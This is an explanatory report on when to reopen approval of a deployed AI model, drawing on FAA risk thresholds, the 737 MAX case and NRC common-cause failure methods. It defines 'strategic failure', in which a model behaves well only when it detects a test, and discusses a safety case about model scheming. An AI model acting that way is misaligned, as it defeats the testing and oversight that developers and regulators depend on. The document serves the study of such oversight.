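# Random, common-mode and strategic failure, and when to reopen the approval of a deployed AI model

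## What it means to reopen an approval, and four ways a product can fail

An approval is a decision that people may use a product. Governments make that decision themselves for aircraft, nuclear reactors and medicines. In the United States, a manufacturer that wants to sell a new airliner applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a type certificate. They agree on which rules the design must meet and how the manufacturer will show that it does. FAA inspectors then examine prototypes and oversee flight tests. According to the FAA's *How it Works* (2026), the certificate approves the design of the aircraft and all its component parts. A separate certificate covers the factory's ability to build to that design. So the main approval is for a design, and thousands of aircraft may fly under it.

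A product's approval always rests on less evidence than its use will supply. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, explains in *Postmarketing Surveillance Programs* that trials before approval involve only several hundred to several thousand patients, too few to reveal every possible side effect. If a drug harms one patient in 20,000, a trial of 3,000 patients will most likely have no cases, however well the company runs it. Once a million people take the drug, it will harm about fifty of them. The FDA therefore keeps collecting reports of adverse reactions from doctors, the public and manufacturers for as long as a drug is on sale.

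A worrying pattern in those reports seldom leads to a ban. The FDA may change the label or write to doctors, but it rarely re-evaluates the approval itself. The FAA usually issues an airworthiness directive, a legally enforceable rule that can require inspections, repairs, or limits on how operators fly the aircraft. Reopening an approval means reconsidering, with evidence from the product's use, whether it should stay in use and on what terms. The regulator may decide that nothing needs to change.

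A reopening threshold is the finding or level of risk at which someone must re-examine an approval. Most reports of trouble have an innocent explanation, reviews are expensive, and the people who would have to start one often have reasons to wait for another report. Agreeing on a threshold beforehand reduces the temptation to wait. If the threshold is too low, every run of bad luck triggers a review, and if it is too high, people get hurt while reports accumulate.

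Some thresholds are numbers, such as a rate of engine failures per flight hour, and aviation authorities have well-developed methods for these. Numerical thresholds depend on a measure of exposure, the amount of use over which failures are counted, such as flight hours for an engine or sessions for an AI model. Three engine failures would be alarming in a thousand flight hours but a fine record in ten million. Other thresholds involve no counting. Under the US rules in eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives* (2002), the FAA issues a directive when it finds an unsafe condition in a product and judges that the same condition is likely to exist or develop in others of the same type design. A single cracked fitting can be enough if the design caused the crack.

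### Who approves an AI model

Neither the United States nor the European Union licenses general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, the way the FAA certifies an aircraft type. Developers mostly approve their own models. For the most advanced models, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) equates accepting the risk with deciding to deploy. Developers often deploy a new model inside the company first, so the decision that matters may come well before the public hears of the model.

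Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that frontier models face mandatory outside testing, as airplanes do, and that the government have the power to block or reverse a release. Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), but federal legislation had largely stalled by the end of November, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026).

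The developer's decision is subject to legal duties and promises. California and New York have passed laws requiring developers to publish a safety framework, which sets out how they evaluate catastrophic risks, and a system card, which describes a model's capabilities and risks. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a companion to Amodei's essay, treats these laws as a minimum to build on. Leaders of six companies also signed a voluntary federal accord with President Trump in September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that the companies promised internal controls, a board committee to read audit reports, and an external auditor to assess whether the controls work. The companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by December 31 (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to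 'monitor model safety'*, 2026), but each company still decides whether to release its models.

The European arrangement is more detailed, but it also leaves the first decision with the developer. Developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act by following a Code of Practice or show compliance in another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under the Code's safety chapter, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, a developer that signs up writes and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk. It goes ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable, and it does not need the consent of the EU's AI Office before release. It must give the Office a report explaining its reasons, including the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold, and update the report if something materially undermines those reasons.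 It must also report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

Regulators can intervene after a model is deployed. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, and to order a recall. It may soon use some of these powers. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that investigations could open as early as December over AI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and three other firms. Fines could reach 3% of yearly sales.

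### The safety case behind the decision

A developer's decision to deploy should rest on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers in rail, aerospace and nuclear power wrote safety cases long before AI developers did. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes their usual form, in which arguments connect each claim about the system to the evidence for it.

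Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main claim is that the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind argues that a model would need both the stealth of a very capable human and a working awareness of its own situation to do such harm. Judging by its results on stand-in tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

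An argument like that can stop being valid. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers of the case noted that some of the missing abilities also make an AI product more useful, so the developer will be working to add them. They concluded that the case should state which observed behaviour would invalidate it. They could not establish whether Google DeepMind had relied on the case when it deployed the model or had written it purely as research. If the case played no part in the decision to deploy, its failure would hardly be a reason to reopen that decision.

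The need for upkeep would not surprise safety engineers. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) blames some of the confusion on AI researchers who think a developer can finish a safety case once and then stop testing. In military practice, engineers keep re-evaluating their plans for a system's possible faults until it goes out of service. Google DeepMind's framework provides for updating safety cases after monitoring deployed models, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls for more detail on what would make an update necessary.

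### What a copy of a model is

An AI model of this kind is a very long list of numbers, called weights, set by training. To deploy the model, a developer loads the weights onto many machines, each of which handles many conversations or tasks at once. A copy is one instance of the model running one session. A popular model has an enormous number of copies running at any moment, and all copies of a version use the same weights.

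They still behave differently because they receive different inputs and because the software picks their words partly by chance. A copy's input includes the user's request, the developer's standing instructions, and any documents or web pages brought in during the session. From that input the model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Two copies given exactly the same question may diverge at the tenth word and finish with different answers.

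Two aircraft of the same type differ because they left the factory with slightly different rivets, they have flown different routes, and different mechanics have maintained them. Copies of an AI model don't differ in these ways, because they do not wear out and every session starts from the same weights. When a chatbot seems to remember a user, the software has usually added notes from earlier sessions to the input.

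One approval therefore covers every copy of a version, much as a type certificate covers every aircraft of a type. But an AI system can change after approval. Lee and colleagues point out that manufacturers freeze aircraft software after certification, whereas AI developers keep retraining their systems and connecting them to new tools, sometimes without telling the businesses that build on them. Retraining produces new weights and so a new version, which the old evidence may not describe. New tools can change what the copies do even though the weights stay the same.

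### Random, common-mode, elicited and strategic failure

Random failures occur independently in each unit, and counting them gives an estimate of their rate. Wheel bearings, for example, wear at different speeds depending on load, dirt and small differences in the steel, and one car's bearing has no effect on the next car's. Nobody can tell which bearings will fail this month, but a garage that has looked after thousands of cars can predict fairly well how many will.

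A common-mode failure, also called a common-cause failure, happens when several units fail from one shared cause, such as a design fault. Suppose a company makes water valves with a rubber seal that stiffens in hard frost. Every valve has the fault from the day it leaves the factory. The valves work perfectly through five mild winters, then stick all over town on one very cold night. A second valve of the same make doesn't help as a backup, because it has the same fault.

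An elicited failure appears when an attacker or a situation supplies the input that triggers it. For example, a padlock might resist every wrong key and any amount of pulling, but spring open when tapped on one particular spot. The number of thefts would depend mostly on how many thieves know about the spot, so it could go from none to thousands in the week after someone posts a video, without any change to the padlock. The padlock could also open without a thief, if the rattling of a van happened to tap it in the right place.

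A strategic failure depends on whether the system infers that it is being tested or watched. For example, a driver might slow down only for speed cameras. The cameras measure speed accurately, but their records show a careful driver, and more visible cameras would add records without showing how the person drives on the rest of the road. An AI model's failure can be strategic without malice or an elaborate plan, as long as the model's behaviour changes with signs that a test is under way.

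These categories describe how a failure comes about, and a single event can fit several of them. The padlock's failure is elicited, and it is also common-mode because every lock of that make opens to the same tap. Or suppose an odd phrase gets a chatbot to give instructions it should refuse. The failure is elicited because it does not happen without the phrase, and common-mode because every copy has the same weights. It is also partly random, because the software samples the output and the phrase may work on only one attempt in five. If the chatbot also refuses whenever a session resembles a safety test, the failure is strategic as well.

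Elicited and strategic failure are easy to confuse, because "nobody seems to be watching" is itself a kind of situation, but they have to be tested differently. A tester who has heard about the padlock can tap one on a bench and see it open. To catch the driver speeding, a tester has to hide the camera, and a clean record could mean either that the driver is careful or that the camera was not hidden well enough.

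A threshold on the failure rate works for the bearings. The valves produce no reports for five winters and then hundreds in one night, which look like hundreds of separate faults but come from a single one. Thefts of padlocked bicycles may fall below the threshold because the police arrested a gang, even though every padlock still opens with a tap. The driver's record may improve because the driver has become better at spotting cameras. None of these problems comes from miscounting. A developer or regulator deciding when to reopen the approval of an AI model needs to know whether any threshold can do better. Every copy of the model has the same faults, and some of them may appear only with the right input, or only when no test seems to be under way.

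## Random failure and the failure-rate thresholds built on it

Aviation regulators forecast failures of aircraft parts and then estimate how many people those failures will kill. The FAA does this for airliners and other large aircraft with its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM).

FAA engineers use TARAM when a problem appears in aircraft already in service. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) describes the process. The FAA screens incoming reports and quickly judges each one. If the danger looks urgent, it orders action immediately and analyses the risk later. Otherwise, an engineer calculates the risk and a review board decides whether to issue an airworthiness directive.

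The FAA published the first handbook for the method in 2011. By March 2025 it had put out a draft replacement for comment, according to MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025), a notice from a trade association of aircraft-parts makers. The draft keeps the basic formula from 2011 but revises some of the values used with it. No final version appears to have followed.

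### From a count to a number of deaths

The calculation in the draft of the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* has four parts. Frequency (F) is how often the fault occurs, calculated as the number of cases so far divided by the flight hours so far. Exposure is the number of hours the affected aircraft have left to fly, which is daily use (U) times the number of aircraft (Σ) times the days remaining (T). Conditional probability (CP) is the chance that the fault, once it occurs, ends in a particular kind of accident. Severity is based on past accidents of that kind. The FAA divides the number of people killed by the number on board to get a fatal injury ratio (FIR), and multiplies this ratio by the number of people an aircraft carries (EO) when it wants the result in deaths.

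- Expected deaths = F × (U × Σ × T) × CP × FIR × EO
- Weighted events = F × (U × Σ × T) × CP × FIR
- Individual risk per flight hour = F × CP × FIR

A weighted event is an accident scaled by the share of people on board it kills. A crash that kills everyone counts as 1, and one that kills half counts as 0.5. The first two formulas measure fleet risk, the total harm from all the affected aircraft over their remaining life. Individual risk is the danger to one person during one hour in the air, so its formula does not include exposure.

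The FAA compares the results with these guideline values:

| Measure | Guideline value | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet risk over the remaining life, with no mandatory fix | 3 deaths, or 0.02 weighted events if the aircraft carries fewer than 150 people | Deciding whether there is a safety issue |
| Individual risk with no mandatory fix | 1 in 10 million per flight hour | Deciding whether there is a safety issue |
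| Fleet risk while operators carry out the fix | 3 deaths or 0.02 weighted events; 1 death or 0.0067 if the fix is meant to prevent a second catastrophic accident on a passenger airline flight | Deciding how long the fix may take |
| Individual risk while operators carry out the fix | 1 in 1 million per flight hour | Considering urgent action |
| Individual risk while operators carry out the fix | 1 in 100,000 per flight hour | Keeping the aircraft out of passenger service |

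The two fleet values agree for an aircraft carrying 150 people, since 0.02 crashes that each kill all 150 would mean 3 deaths on average. For smaller aircraft the weighted measure is stricter, which stops them from passing simply because each crash kills fewer people.

The FAA calls these numbers guidelines. *Risk Assessment Methodology for Transport Category Airplanes*, the draft policy that accompanies the handbook, states that they do not limit or compel action. Under the draft, the risk figure is one factor among several, and the agency can issue a directive before calculating it. The FAA also warns its engineers not to use TARAM to validate or invalidate the original certification. A bad result normally leads to a directive and leaves the type certificate in place.

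### A worked example with nine short circuits

The handbook's example concerns an imaginary airliner. On one aircraft, a capacitor in the control box for the passenger entertainment system short-circuits, producing smoke and sparks. An FAA engineer searches the records and finds eight earlier cases. In one of the nine, the short circuit burned through the metal case meant to contain a fire.

The fleet has had 9 short circuits in 8.64 million flight hours, or 1.04 per million hours. Over the remaining 33 years, an average of 335 aircraft will each fly 2.1 hours a day, about 8.5 million hours in all. At the same rate, the engineer should expect about nine more short circuits.

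Most of them will do no harm. One case in nine burned through the box, and senior engineers guess that 1 burn-through in 20 would start a fire that nobody could put out. Dust and other flammable material collect around the box, and the cabin crew can't easily reach it, so the engineer gives such a fire a 9 in 10 chance of bringing the aircraft down. Multiplying 1/9 by 1/20 by 9/10 gives 0.005, or one crash for every 200 short circuits. (The worksheet printed with the example gives the fire step as 1 in 4. That looks like a mistake, because its own total of 0.005 only works with 1 in 20.)

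Nine short circuits, each with a 0.005 chance of causing a crash, give about 0.044 expected crashes. Uncontrolled crashes have historically killed 68% of the people on board, which brings the fleet risk to 0.03 weighted events. That is above the guideline of 0.02, and the example ends by recommending a directive. Individual risk is 3.5 in a billion per flight hour, and its guideline is nearly thirty times higher. The capacitor poses very little risk to a passenger on any one flight, but over 8.5 million hours the risk adds up to enough that the FAA would rather fix the problem.

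This conclusion depends heavily on the guess about how often a burn-through starts an uncontrollable fire. At 1 in 30, the fleet risk would fall to 0.02 and the case for a directive would be marginal. At 1 in 40, it would be 0.015 and the issue would pass. None of these rates comes from a count, because no short circuit has yet started such a fire.

The counted inputs are also uncertain. If short circuits occur independently at a steady rate, a count of nine is consistent with a true average anywhere from about four to seventeen. One burn-through in nine cases is consistent with a true share anywhere from well under 1% to nearly half. The fleet risk of 0.03 is the middle of a very wide range that includes the guideline.

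In a 2022 review, the National Academies criticized FAA guidance for comparing only the best estimate with the guideline value. Engineers sometimes varied one input at a time, but nobody calculated how uncertain the final figure was when all the inputs were uncertain together. If the whole range of uncertainty lies on one side of the guideline value, the decision is clear. The reviewers thought the cases where the range extends to both sides had the most potential for unsafe decisions. They recommended that the FAA write down how to handle these cases, either by collecting more data or by giving more weight to other protections, such as backup systems and safety margins.

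The draft partly addresses this by recommending that engineers rerun the calculation with high and low inputs, particularly when the uncertainty is large or the result exceeds two-thirds of the guideline. It also tells them to vary only one or two inputs and never to set everything to its worst value at once, because the FAA wants the most likely outcome and has limited staff to handle false alarms. That is reasonable for an agency with thousands of reports to sort, but it means nobody will have calculated the result if several inputs are wrong in the same direction.

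### Engine shutdowns over the ocean

Aviation has another rate threshold that works more like a tripwire. A twin-engine airliner crossing an ocean may be hours from the nearest runway, and if one engine stops, the other has to last until landing. The rules for these flights, known as ETOPS, limit how far an aircraft may fly from an airport based on how often its type of engine shuts down in flight. The FAA put the current version into regulation in 2007 with its rule *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes*.

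*Appendix K* of the FAA's design rules normally requires a new combination of aircraft and engine to have 250,000 engine-hours of experience. To qualify for routes up to 120 minutes from an airport, the combination must average no more than 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours across the world fleet over the past twelve months. The limit is 0.02 for routes up to 180 minutes and 0.01 for routes beyond 180 minutes.

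The limits still apply after approval. Under a federal regulation republished by the site CustomsMobile, the makers of the aircraft and engine must issue service information to operators to keep the world-fleet rate at or below the limit. The FAA's advisory circular *AC 120-42B* (2008) covers how airlines get permission for these flights, and the matching airline rule sets thresholds of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours, depending on the distance. These are reopening thresholds, because an airline that exceeds its threshold must review its whole operation for common causes and systemic errors, and report to the FAA.

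The limit on engine shutdowns tightens with distance by enough to more than offset the added risk of a longer diversion. At 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, each engine stops on average once in 20,000 hours. On a ten-hour flight, there is about 1 chance in 1,000 that one of the two engines will stop, and then 1 chance in 10,000 that the other will stop during a two-hour diversion. Both therefore stop on about 1 flight in 10 million. At 0.02 per 1,000 hours and a three-hour diversion, the figure is about 1 in 40 million.

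That multiplication is valid only if the engines fail independently. In 1983 an Eastern Air Lines jet lost oil from all three engines on one flight because mechanics had left the same seals off each one. The crew restarted an engine and landed in Miami. That engine type's shutdown rate had almost nothing to do with the danger, which is presumably why the airline rule requires a search for common causes as well as for the worst engine.

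The strictest limit is also hard to check early. A combination with exactly 250,000 engine-hours and a true rate of 0.01 per 1,000 would be expected to have two or three shutdowns. One more or one fewer by chance would change the measured rate by 0.004 per 1,000.

### What has to be true for the count to work

TARAM and the shutdown limits both depend on four assumptions, and the FAA knows about all of them.

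The failure rate has to be constant, meaning that an old part is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. Many electronic parts come close to this, but metal that bends with every flight wears out. If engineers aren't sure, they fit a Weibull distribution, whose shape parameter β shows how the failure rate changes with age. A β of about 1 means a constant rate, a higher value means wear-out, and a lower value means parts tend to fail early. For wear-out, the FAA replaces the simple multiplication with a forecast based on each aircraft's age. In its example, three of a fleet of 53 ageing cargo aircraft have cracks in the wing, and the forecast is that 3.2 more will develop dangerous cracks before retirement. Ground staff have found every crack so far by noticing leaking fuel, so the engineer assumes they will miss only 1 in 20. Each missed crack would break up the aircraft and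 kill everyone aboard, which gives a fleet risk of 0.16, eight times the guideline.

The expected number of failures is frequency times exposure whether or not the failures are independent, but the estimate is less reliable when they aren't. If nine capacitors fail for nine separate reasons, they give a fairly good estimate of the failure rate. If all nine came from one bad batch, the engineer has learned a lot about that batch and next to nothing about other capacitors. In such cases, the FAA says to analyse only the aircraft with the suspect parts.

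Independence also matters when engineers estimate the risk of an accident by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that lead to it. The National Academies pointed out that one failure usually makes the next more likely, so multiplying each step's ordinary probability understates the risk. The correct figure for each step is its probability given that the earlier steps have happened. Engineers can estimate this from records if such chains of failures have occurred often enough, but for rare and deadly ones they mostly rely on judgement.

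The third assumption is that future use will resemble past use. The FAA allows for changes it can foresee, such as a shrinking fleet or longer daily flying. It also uses a higher individual risk for flights under special conditions, if at least ten real future flights will encounter those conditions. The draft forbids engineers to base that risk figure on the worst case they can imagine. For parts that wear, freeze or overheat, the past is usually a decent guide to which conditions will occur and how often, but it is a poor guide if somebody starts flying the aircraft in a new way or deliberately tries to make it fail.

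Finally, these estimates depend on failures being reported, though some missing reports matter more than others. Suppose that half of all short circuits go unreported because they do no visible harm. The true frequency is then double the estimate, but the share that burn through is half the estimate, so the two errors cancel when multiplied. An unreported burn-through would make the result too low. Faults that stay hidden until the next inspection are a bigger problem, because the aircraft keeps flying with them. The FAA's correction for this can be very large. If flights last two hours and inspections come every 1,000 hours, a hidden fault is present on about 250 times as many flights as a fault that mechanics find and fix straight away. When nobody has seen any failures, the draft has engineers use 0.693 in place of the count, but this convention is a poor guide to how much a clean record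 proves.

The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence that stops a part from working as intended. The definition excludes errors, including mistakes in requirements, design or implementation, even though they may cause failures. The formulas need an event that happens at some rate, and a design error has no rate because it is present on every flight. For an error that exists throughout the fleet, the FAA tells engineers to use the frequency of some other event further along the causal chain and put everything else into the conditional probability. This is sensible, but it moves most of the uncertainty into the input with the least data.

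### The 737 MAX

On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing had given the MAX new software, MCAS, that relied on one sensor at a time and pushed the nose down when the aircraft appeared to be pointing up too steeply. Lion Air's aircraft had a faulty sensor, and the software kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up. Nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that pointed crews to an existing procedure for cutting power to the motor that moves the horizontal tail.

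The software did what Boeing had designed it to do, so its behaviour was not a failure in the FAA's sense. The event that could be given a frequency was a bad sensor reading, and whether that led to a crash depended on the pilots.

In early December FAA engineers ran the TARAM calculation, assuming that 1 crew in 100 would fail to cope. They estimated that without a software fix the MAX would have about 15 fatal accidents and roughly 2,900 deaths over the life of a fleet they expected to reach about 4,800 aircraft. The House transportation committee published the result a year later. Fifteen crashes with few survivors would be around 750 times the guideline then in force, which was 0.02 weighted events.

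The threshold worked, in that five weeks after the crash the FAA had calculated a risk high enough to make a fix mandatory. But the MAX kept flying while Boeing rewrote the software. Ali Bahrami, then the FAA's head of aviation safety, defended this at a Senate hearing in July 2019, saying officials had always known the software would need changing and believed, based on their risk assessment, that they had enough time to do it.

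Rough arithmetic helps explain his answer. Fifteen accidents over the 30 to 45 years the fleet would fly is one every two or three years, but that forecast assumed thousands of aircraft, and only about 350 were flying that winter. At the forecast rate, those 350 would have taken five to eight months to reach 3 expected deaths, the guideline for the period while operators carry out a fix. Averaged over normal airline flying, the individual risk would have been about 3 in 100 million per flight hour, below its own guideline. The decision to keep flying was therefore consistent with the method, even with a forecast of 2,900 deaths.

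On March 10, 2019, a little over three months after the analysis, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed and killed all 157 people on board. Based on the forecast, the chance of another crash in that time was under 1%. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after most other countries had.

A 1% event can happen, but there was already reason to doubt the forecast in December. The draft handbook tells engineers to check whether a calculation predicts the accidents that have already occurred. The MAX had been in service for about 17 months before the Lion Air crash, with an average of perhaps 100 aircraft flying. The forecast rate implies about 0.01 accidents in that period, but one had occurred.

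The most doubtful input is the assumption that 1 crew in 100 would fail to recover. By then, two crews had faced the faulty software, both on the same Lion Air aircraft, and one had crashed. The other, on the previous flight, had recovered with help from an off-duty pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. Replacing 1 in 100 with one-half gives 0.5 to 0.8 expected accidents before December 2018, in line with what happened. It also raises the individual risk above 1 in 1 million per flight hour, where the FAA's guidelines call for considering urgent action.

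Two crews are very little evidence, and neither had seen the emergency directive. The FAA could reasonably expect pilots who had read it to do better. But a failure rate well below one-half would still have changed the decision. If 1 crew in 10 failed, the fleet would have reached 3 expected deaths in two or three weeks, before Boeing could have finished new software. According to Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, the 1 in 100 figure was already based on crews following the directive within ten seconds, amid many alarms. The Ethiopian crew did cut the power to the tail motor, as the directive instructed, but they couldn't move the tail by hand at that speed and restored the power.

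Steve Dickson, who became FAA administrator after the crashes, conceded at the committee's hearing in December 2019 that the result had not been satisfactory. No TARAM result would have settled the decision for his predecessors. The National Academies noted that the FAA gives its engineers no threshold for grounding an aircraft, and agreed that it shouldn't, since only the administrator can make that decision. But they thought the administrator should see and understand the TARAM results when the consequences are serious.

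### What the reviewers wanted changed

Congress ordered the National Academies' review of TARAM in the law it passed after the two crashes. The reviewers thought its basic structure was reasonable, including the chain of events and the separate treatment of constant and wear-out failures. But they found no mechanism for assessing how reliable pilots, cabin crew and mechanics are in the situations they actually face, and no documented way of analysing software errors in terms of probability. Nuclear regulators have methods for estimating human error from simulator data, and those methods would have been a better source for the MAX figure than a round number.

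The reviewers also found that TARAM had no model for one cause disabling several parts at once. The FAA's Seattle office, which handles Boeing's aircraft, covers this by asking whether a foreseeable single failure, chain of failures or common cause could lead to a catastrophe. If the answer is yes, that is enough to classify the condition as unsafe, whatever the calculated risk. The reviewers wanted the FAA to look into calculating the probabilities of these failures as the nuclear industry does. For the MAX, though, where a single bad sensor could start the accident sequence, the yes-or-no question was more useful than the calculation because the answer didn't depend on a guess about how pilots would react.

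The FAA's organisation was also a weakness. After the engineer who developed the method retired, the agency had only one expert on it left, and the guideline values still rested on accident rates from 2002 to 2006. The reviewers found no documented independent check on the calculations or the decisions based on them. An independent reviewer of the MAX analysis might well have asked where the 1 in 100 figure came from.

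The draft handbook's stricter value for preventing a second catastrophic accident would have changed the MAX calculation even with the wrong input. At the forecast rate, the aircraft flying that winter would have reached 1 expected death in about two months, before the Ethiopian crash. But the draft still has engineers rely on informed judgement when they lack data on how likely a fault is to end in disaster.

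## Common-mode failure, where every unit carries the same fault

Nuclear engineers have worked for half a century on the kind of problem the Eastern Air Lines mechanics created by leaving the same seals off all three engines. A reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down, so plants install two or more of each important pump, valve and emergency generator. The spares protect the plant only if they don't all fail at once. A 1975 study by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) covered such common-mode failures, which the agency now calls common-cause failures.

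According to the NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018), a common-cause failure requires a shared cause and a coupling factor. A shared cause is a single event or deficiency that can make several components fail, such as a design error or a bad maintenance procedure. A coupling factor is the condition that lets that cause reach several components. Suppose the mechanic who services all three of a plant's pumps misunderstands the manual. The misunderstanding is the cause, and the coupling factor is that the same mechanic services every pump. With a different mechanic for each pump, the plant would probably lose only one. Many of the usual defences weaken the coupling, such as staggering tests, assigning different staff and putting spares in separate rooms.

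### The beta factor

The simplest way to put numbers on this is the beta-factor model. Let Q be the probability that a pump fails when the plant needs it. Engineers divide Q into a part that comes from causes affecting only that pump and a part that comes from causes affecting every pump in the group. The Greek letter β stands for the shared fraction:

Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

Three pumps can all fail in two main ways. Each can fail for its own reason, in which case the probabilities multiply. Or one shared cause can stop them all, and its probability counts only once because it only has to happen once:

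P(all three fail) ≈ [(1 − β)Q]³ + βQ

Suppose each pump fails once in 1,000 demands.

| Shared fraction of failures (β) | One pump fails | All three fail | All three fail, given that one has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | certain |

An inspector who divided pump failures by demands would get 1 in 1,000 at all three plants, although the last is a million times as likely as the first to lose all its pumps. To detect the difference, the inspector would have to record which pumps failed together and why.

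Even if only one failure in a million had a shared cause (β = 0.000001), the chance of losing all three pumps would be double what it would be if the pumps failed independently. A fourth independent pump would cut the risk from one in a billion to one in a trillion, but with β at 0.1 the risk would stay at about 1 in 10,000 however many pumps the plant bought.

### The alpha factors

The beta-factor model assumes that a cause disables either one component or the whole group. Real causes sometimes disable two out of three, so the NRC uses a more detailed version, the alpha-factor model. Analysts calculate the alpha factors from records of past failures in groups of a given size. Each factor is the share of events that involved a particular number of components.

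The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for the agency's risk analysts, gives an example with three emergency diesel generators, which power the cooling systems when a plant loses outside electricity. Each has a 2.7% chance of breaking down during its run. About 98.6% of the failure events stop one generator, 1.1% stop two and 0.35% stop all three.

From these figures, the chance that all three generators fail at least partly because of a shared cause is about 1 in 9,500. The chance that they fail through three separate breakdowns is about 1 in 54,000. Shared causes therefore account for roughly 85% of the risk of losing all three, even though only about one failure event in seventy involves more than one generator.

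The method needs a history of failures, which new kinds of fault lack. NRC researchers have tried calculating a separate factor for each type of cause, but the handbook generally advises against using these factors, partly because a design error might be certain to hit every unit and yet have seldom occurred. The records would then make the coupling look weak.

### What the NRC infers from one failure

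When one of the three generators fails, the NRC recalculates the risk, assuming the cause might also have affected the other two. The probability of a common-cause failure rises 37-fold, from about 1 in 9,500 to 1 in 256. Most of the new figure comes from the third alpha factor, the share of failure events that stop all three generators.

Plant operators have often tried to avoid this increase by testing the other generators and reporting that they work. The NRC doesn't accept that as a reason to lower the figure. Even at 1 in 256, the other generators would nearly always pass, so the analyst should expect a pass whether or not the plant has a problem. The agency's analysts also assume that anything that worked during an incident could have failed. Otherwise, the calculated risk of any incident that didn't damage the reactor core would be zero.

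In one of the NRC's examples, a generator failed to start in a monthly test because workers had painted it just after the previous test and the paint had stuck two of its fuel rods in place. The NRC traced the failure to the staff skipping a required check that equipment still works after maintenance. Nobody had recently painted the other generator, but the check applied to every generator and every kind of maintenance, so the next lapse could have stopped that one in a different way. In another example, a plant had left a plastic shipping plug in one generator's oil strainer where a metal cap belonged. The four other generators had the right caps, but the purchasing process that had let the plug through served all five.

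The NRC admits that its figures can be too high or too low for a particular case because they average over many causes. It defends them because leaving the probability at its original value would always understate the risk. That argument is convincing for the agency's purpose of judging how dangerous a lapse was. It is weaker for predicting whether the second generator will start tomorrow, since a successful test does show that its fuel rods aren't stuck.

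### One failure in one copy of a model

Copies of an AI model share the same weights, which are their coupling factor. A developer that traces a failure to the weights immediately knows that every copy has the same fault. Any copy that receives the same input will fail with the same probability. For pumps, analysts need decades of records to estimate how often a fault in one extends to the next.

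Copies that share a fault don't all have to fail at the same moment. Suppose a coding assistant deletes the wrong files when two folders have nearly identical names, and users report this once in ten million sessions. That rate mostly reflects how rarely people name their folders that way. If a popular project template starts creating such folders next month, the rate could rise a thousandfold without any change to the model. The NRC's approach is a better guide than the rate, because the first report would lead the developer to ask what caused the deletion, which other copies have the same fault, and how bad it would be if the conditions became common.

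The painted generator also shows why it matters to look for a cause beyond the individual failure. A developer could add a rule about similar folder names and close the report. But if training had left the model too ready to delete things without checking, that rule would leave the underlying fault in place, just as scraping the paint off one generator would leave the others painted.

Models make mistakes too often for a developer to re-examine an approval after each one. The NRC doesn't do that either. Its analysts put the higher probability into a risk model of the whole plant and calculate how much the chance of core damage goes up. A developer could likewise ignore a wrong date in a summary and act on a single case of real help with a biological weapon. But the developer would have to judge severity with much less information, because reactor engineers have mapped in detail the sequences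 of failures that lead to core damage, and nobody has a comparable map for a general-purpose AI model.

### Many industries on one model

The NRC usually limits its calculations to spare components within one system of one reactor. Its preliminary review of 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021 gives some evidence that coupling weakens beyond that, since only about 10% of the events involved similar components in different reactors at the same site. For now, NRC analysts multiply the factors by 0.1 when they calculate the risk of a shared failure across reactors.

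AI products that run on the same version of a model share its faults, so their failures are not independent. A hospital, a bank and a law firm may buy products from three different companies without knowing that all three use the same model version. If a new version starts dropping the last lines of long documents, errors will appear in discharge summaries, loan files and contracts in the same week, and each customer may take them for a local software problem. A regulator that oversees only hospitals would see at most one of the three cases. Somebody has to collect reports by model version, and the developer is the obvious candidate.

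Ordinary software has already failed this way. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines, banks and hospitals lost systems on the same morning. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in little more than an hour, but many crashed machines couldn't download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

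### Why the rules for software avoid failure rates

Software doesn't wear out. If a program contains an error, it will go wrong every time the triggering conditions occur, on every machine that runs it. Engineers call such faults systematic, to distinguish them from the random failures of hardware.

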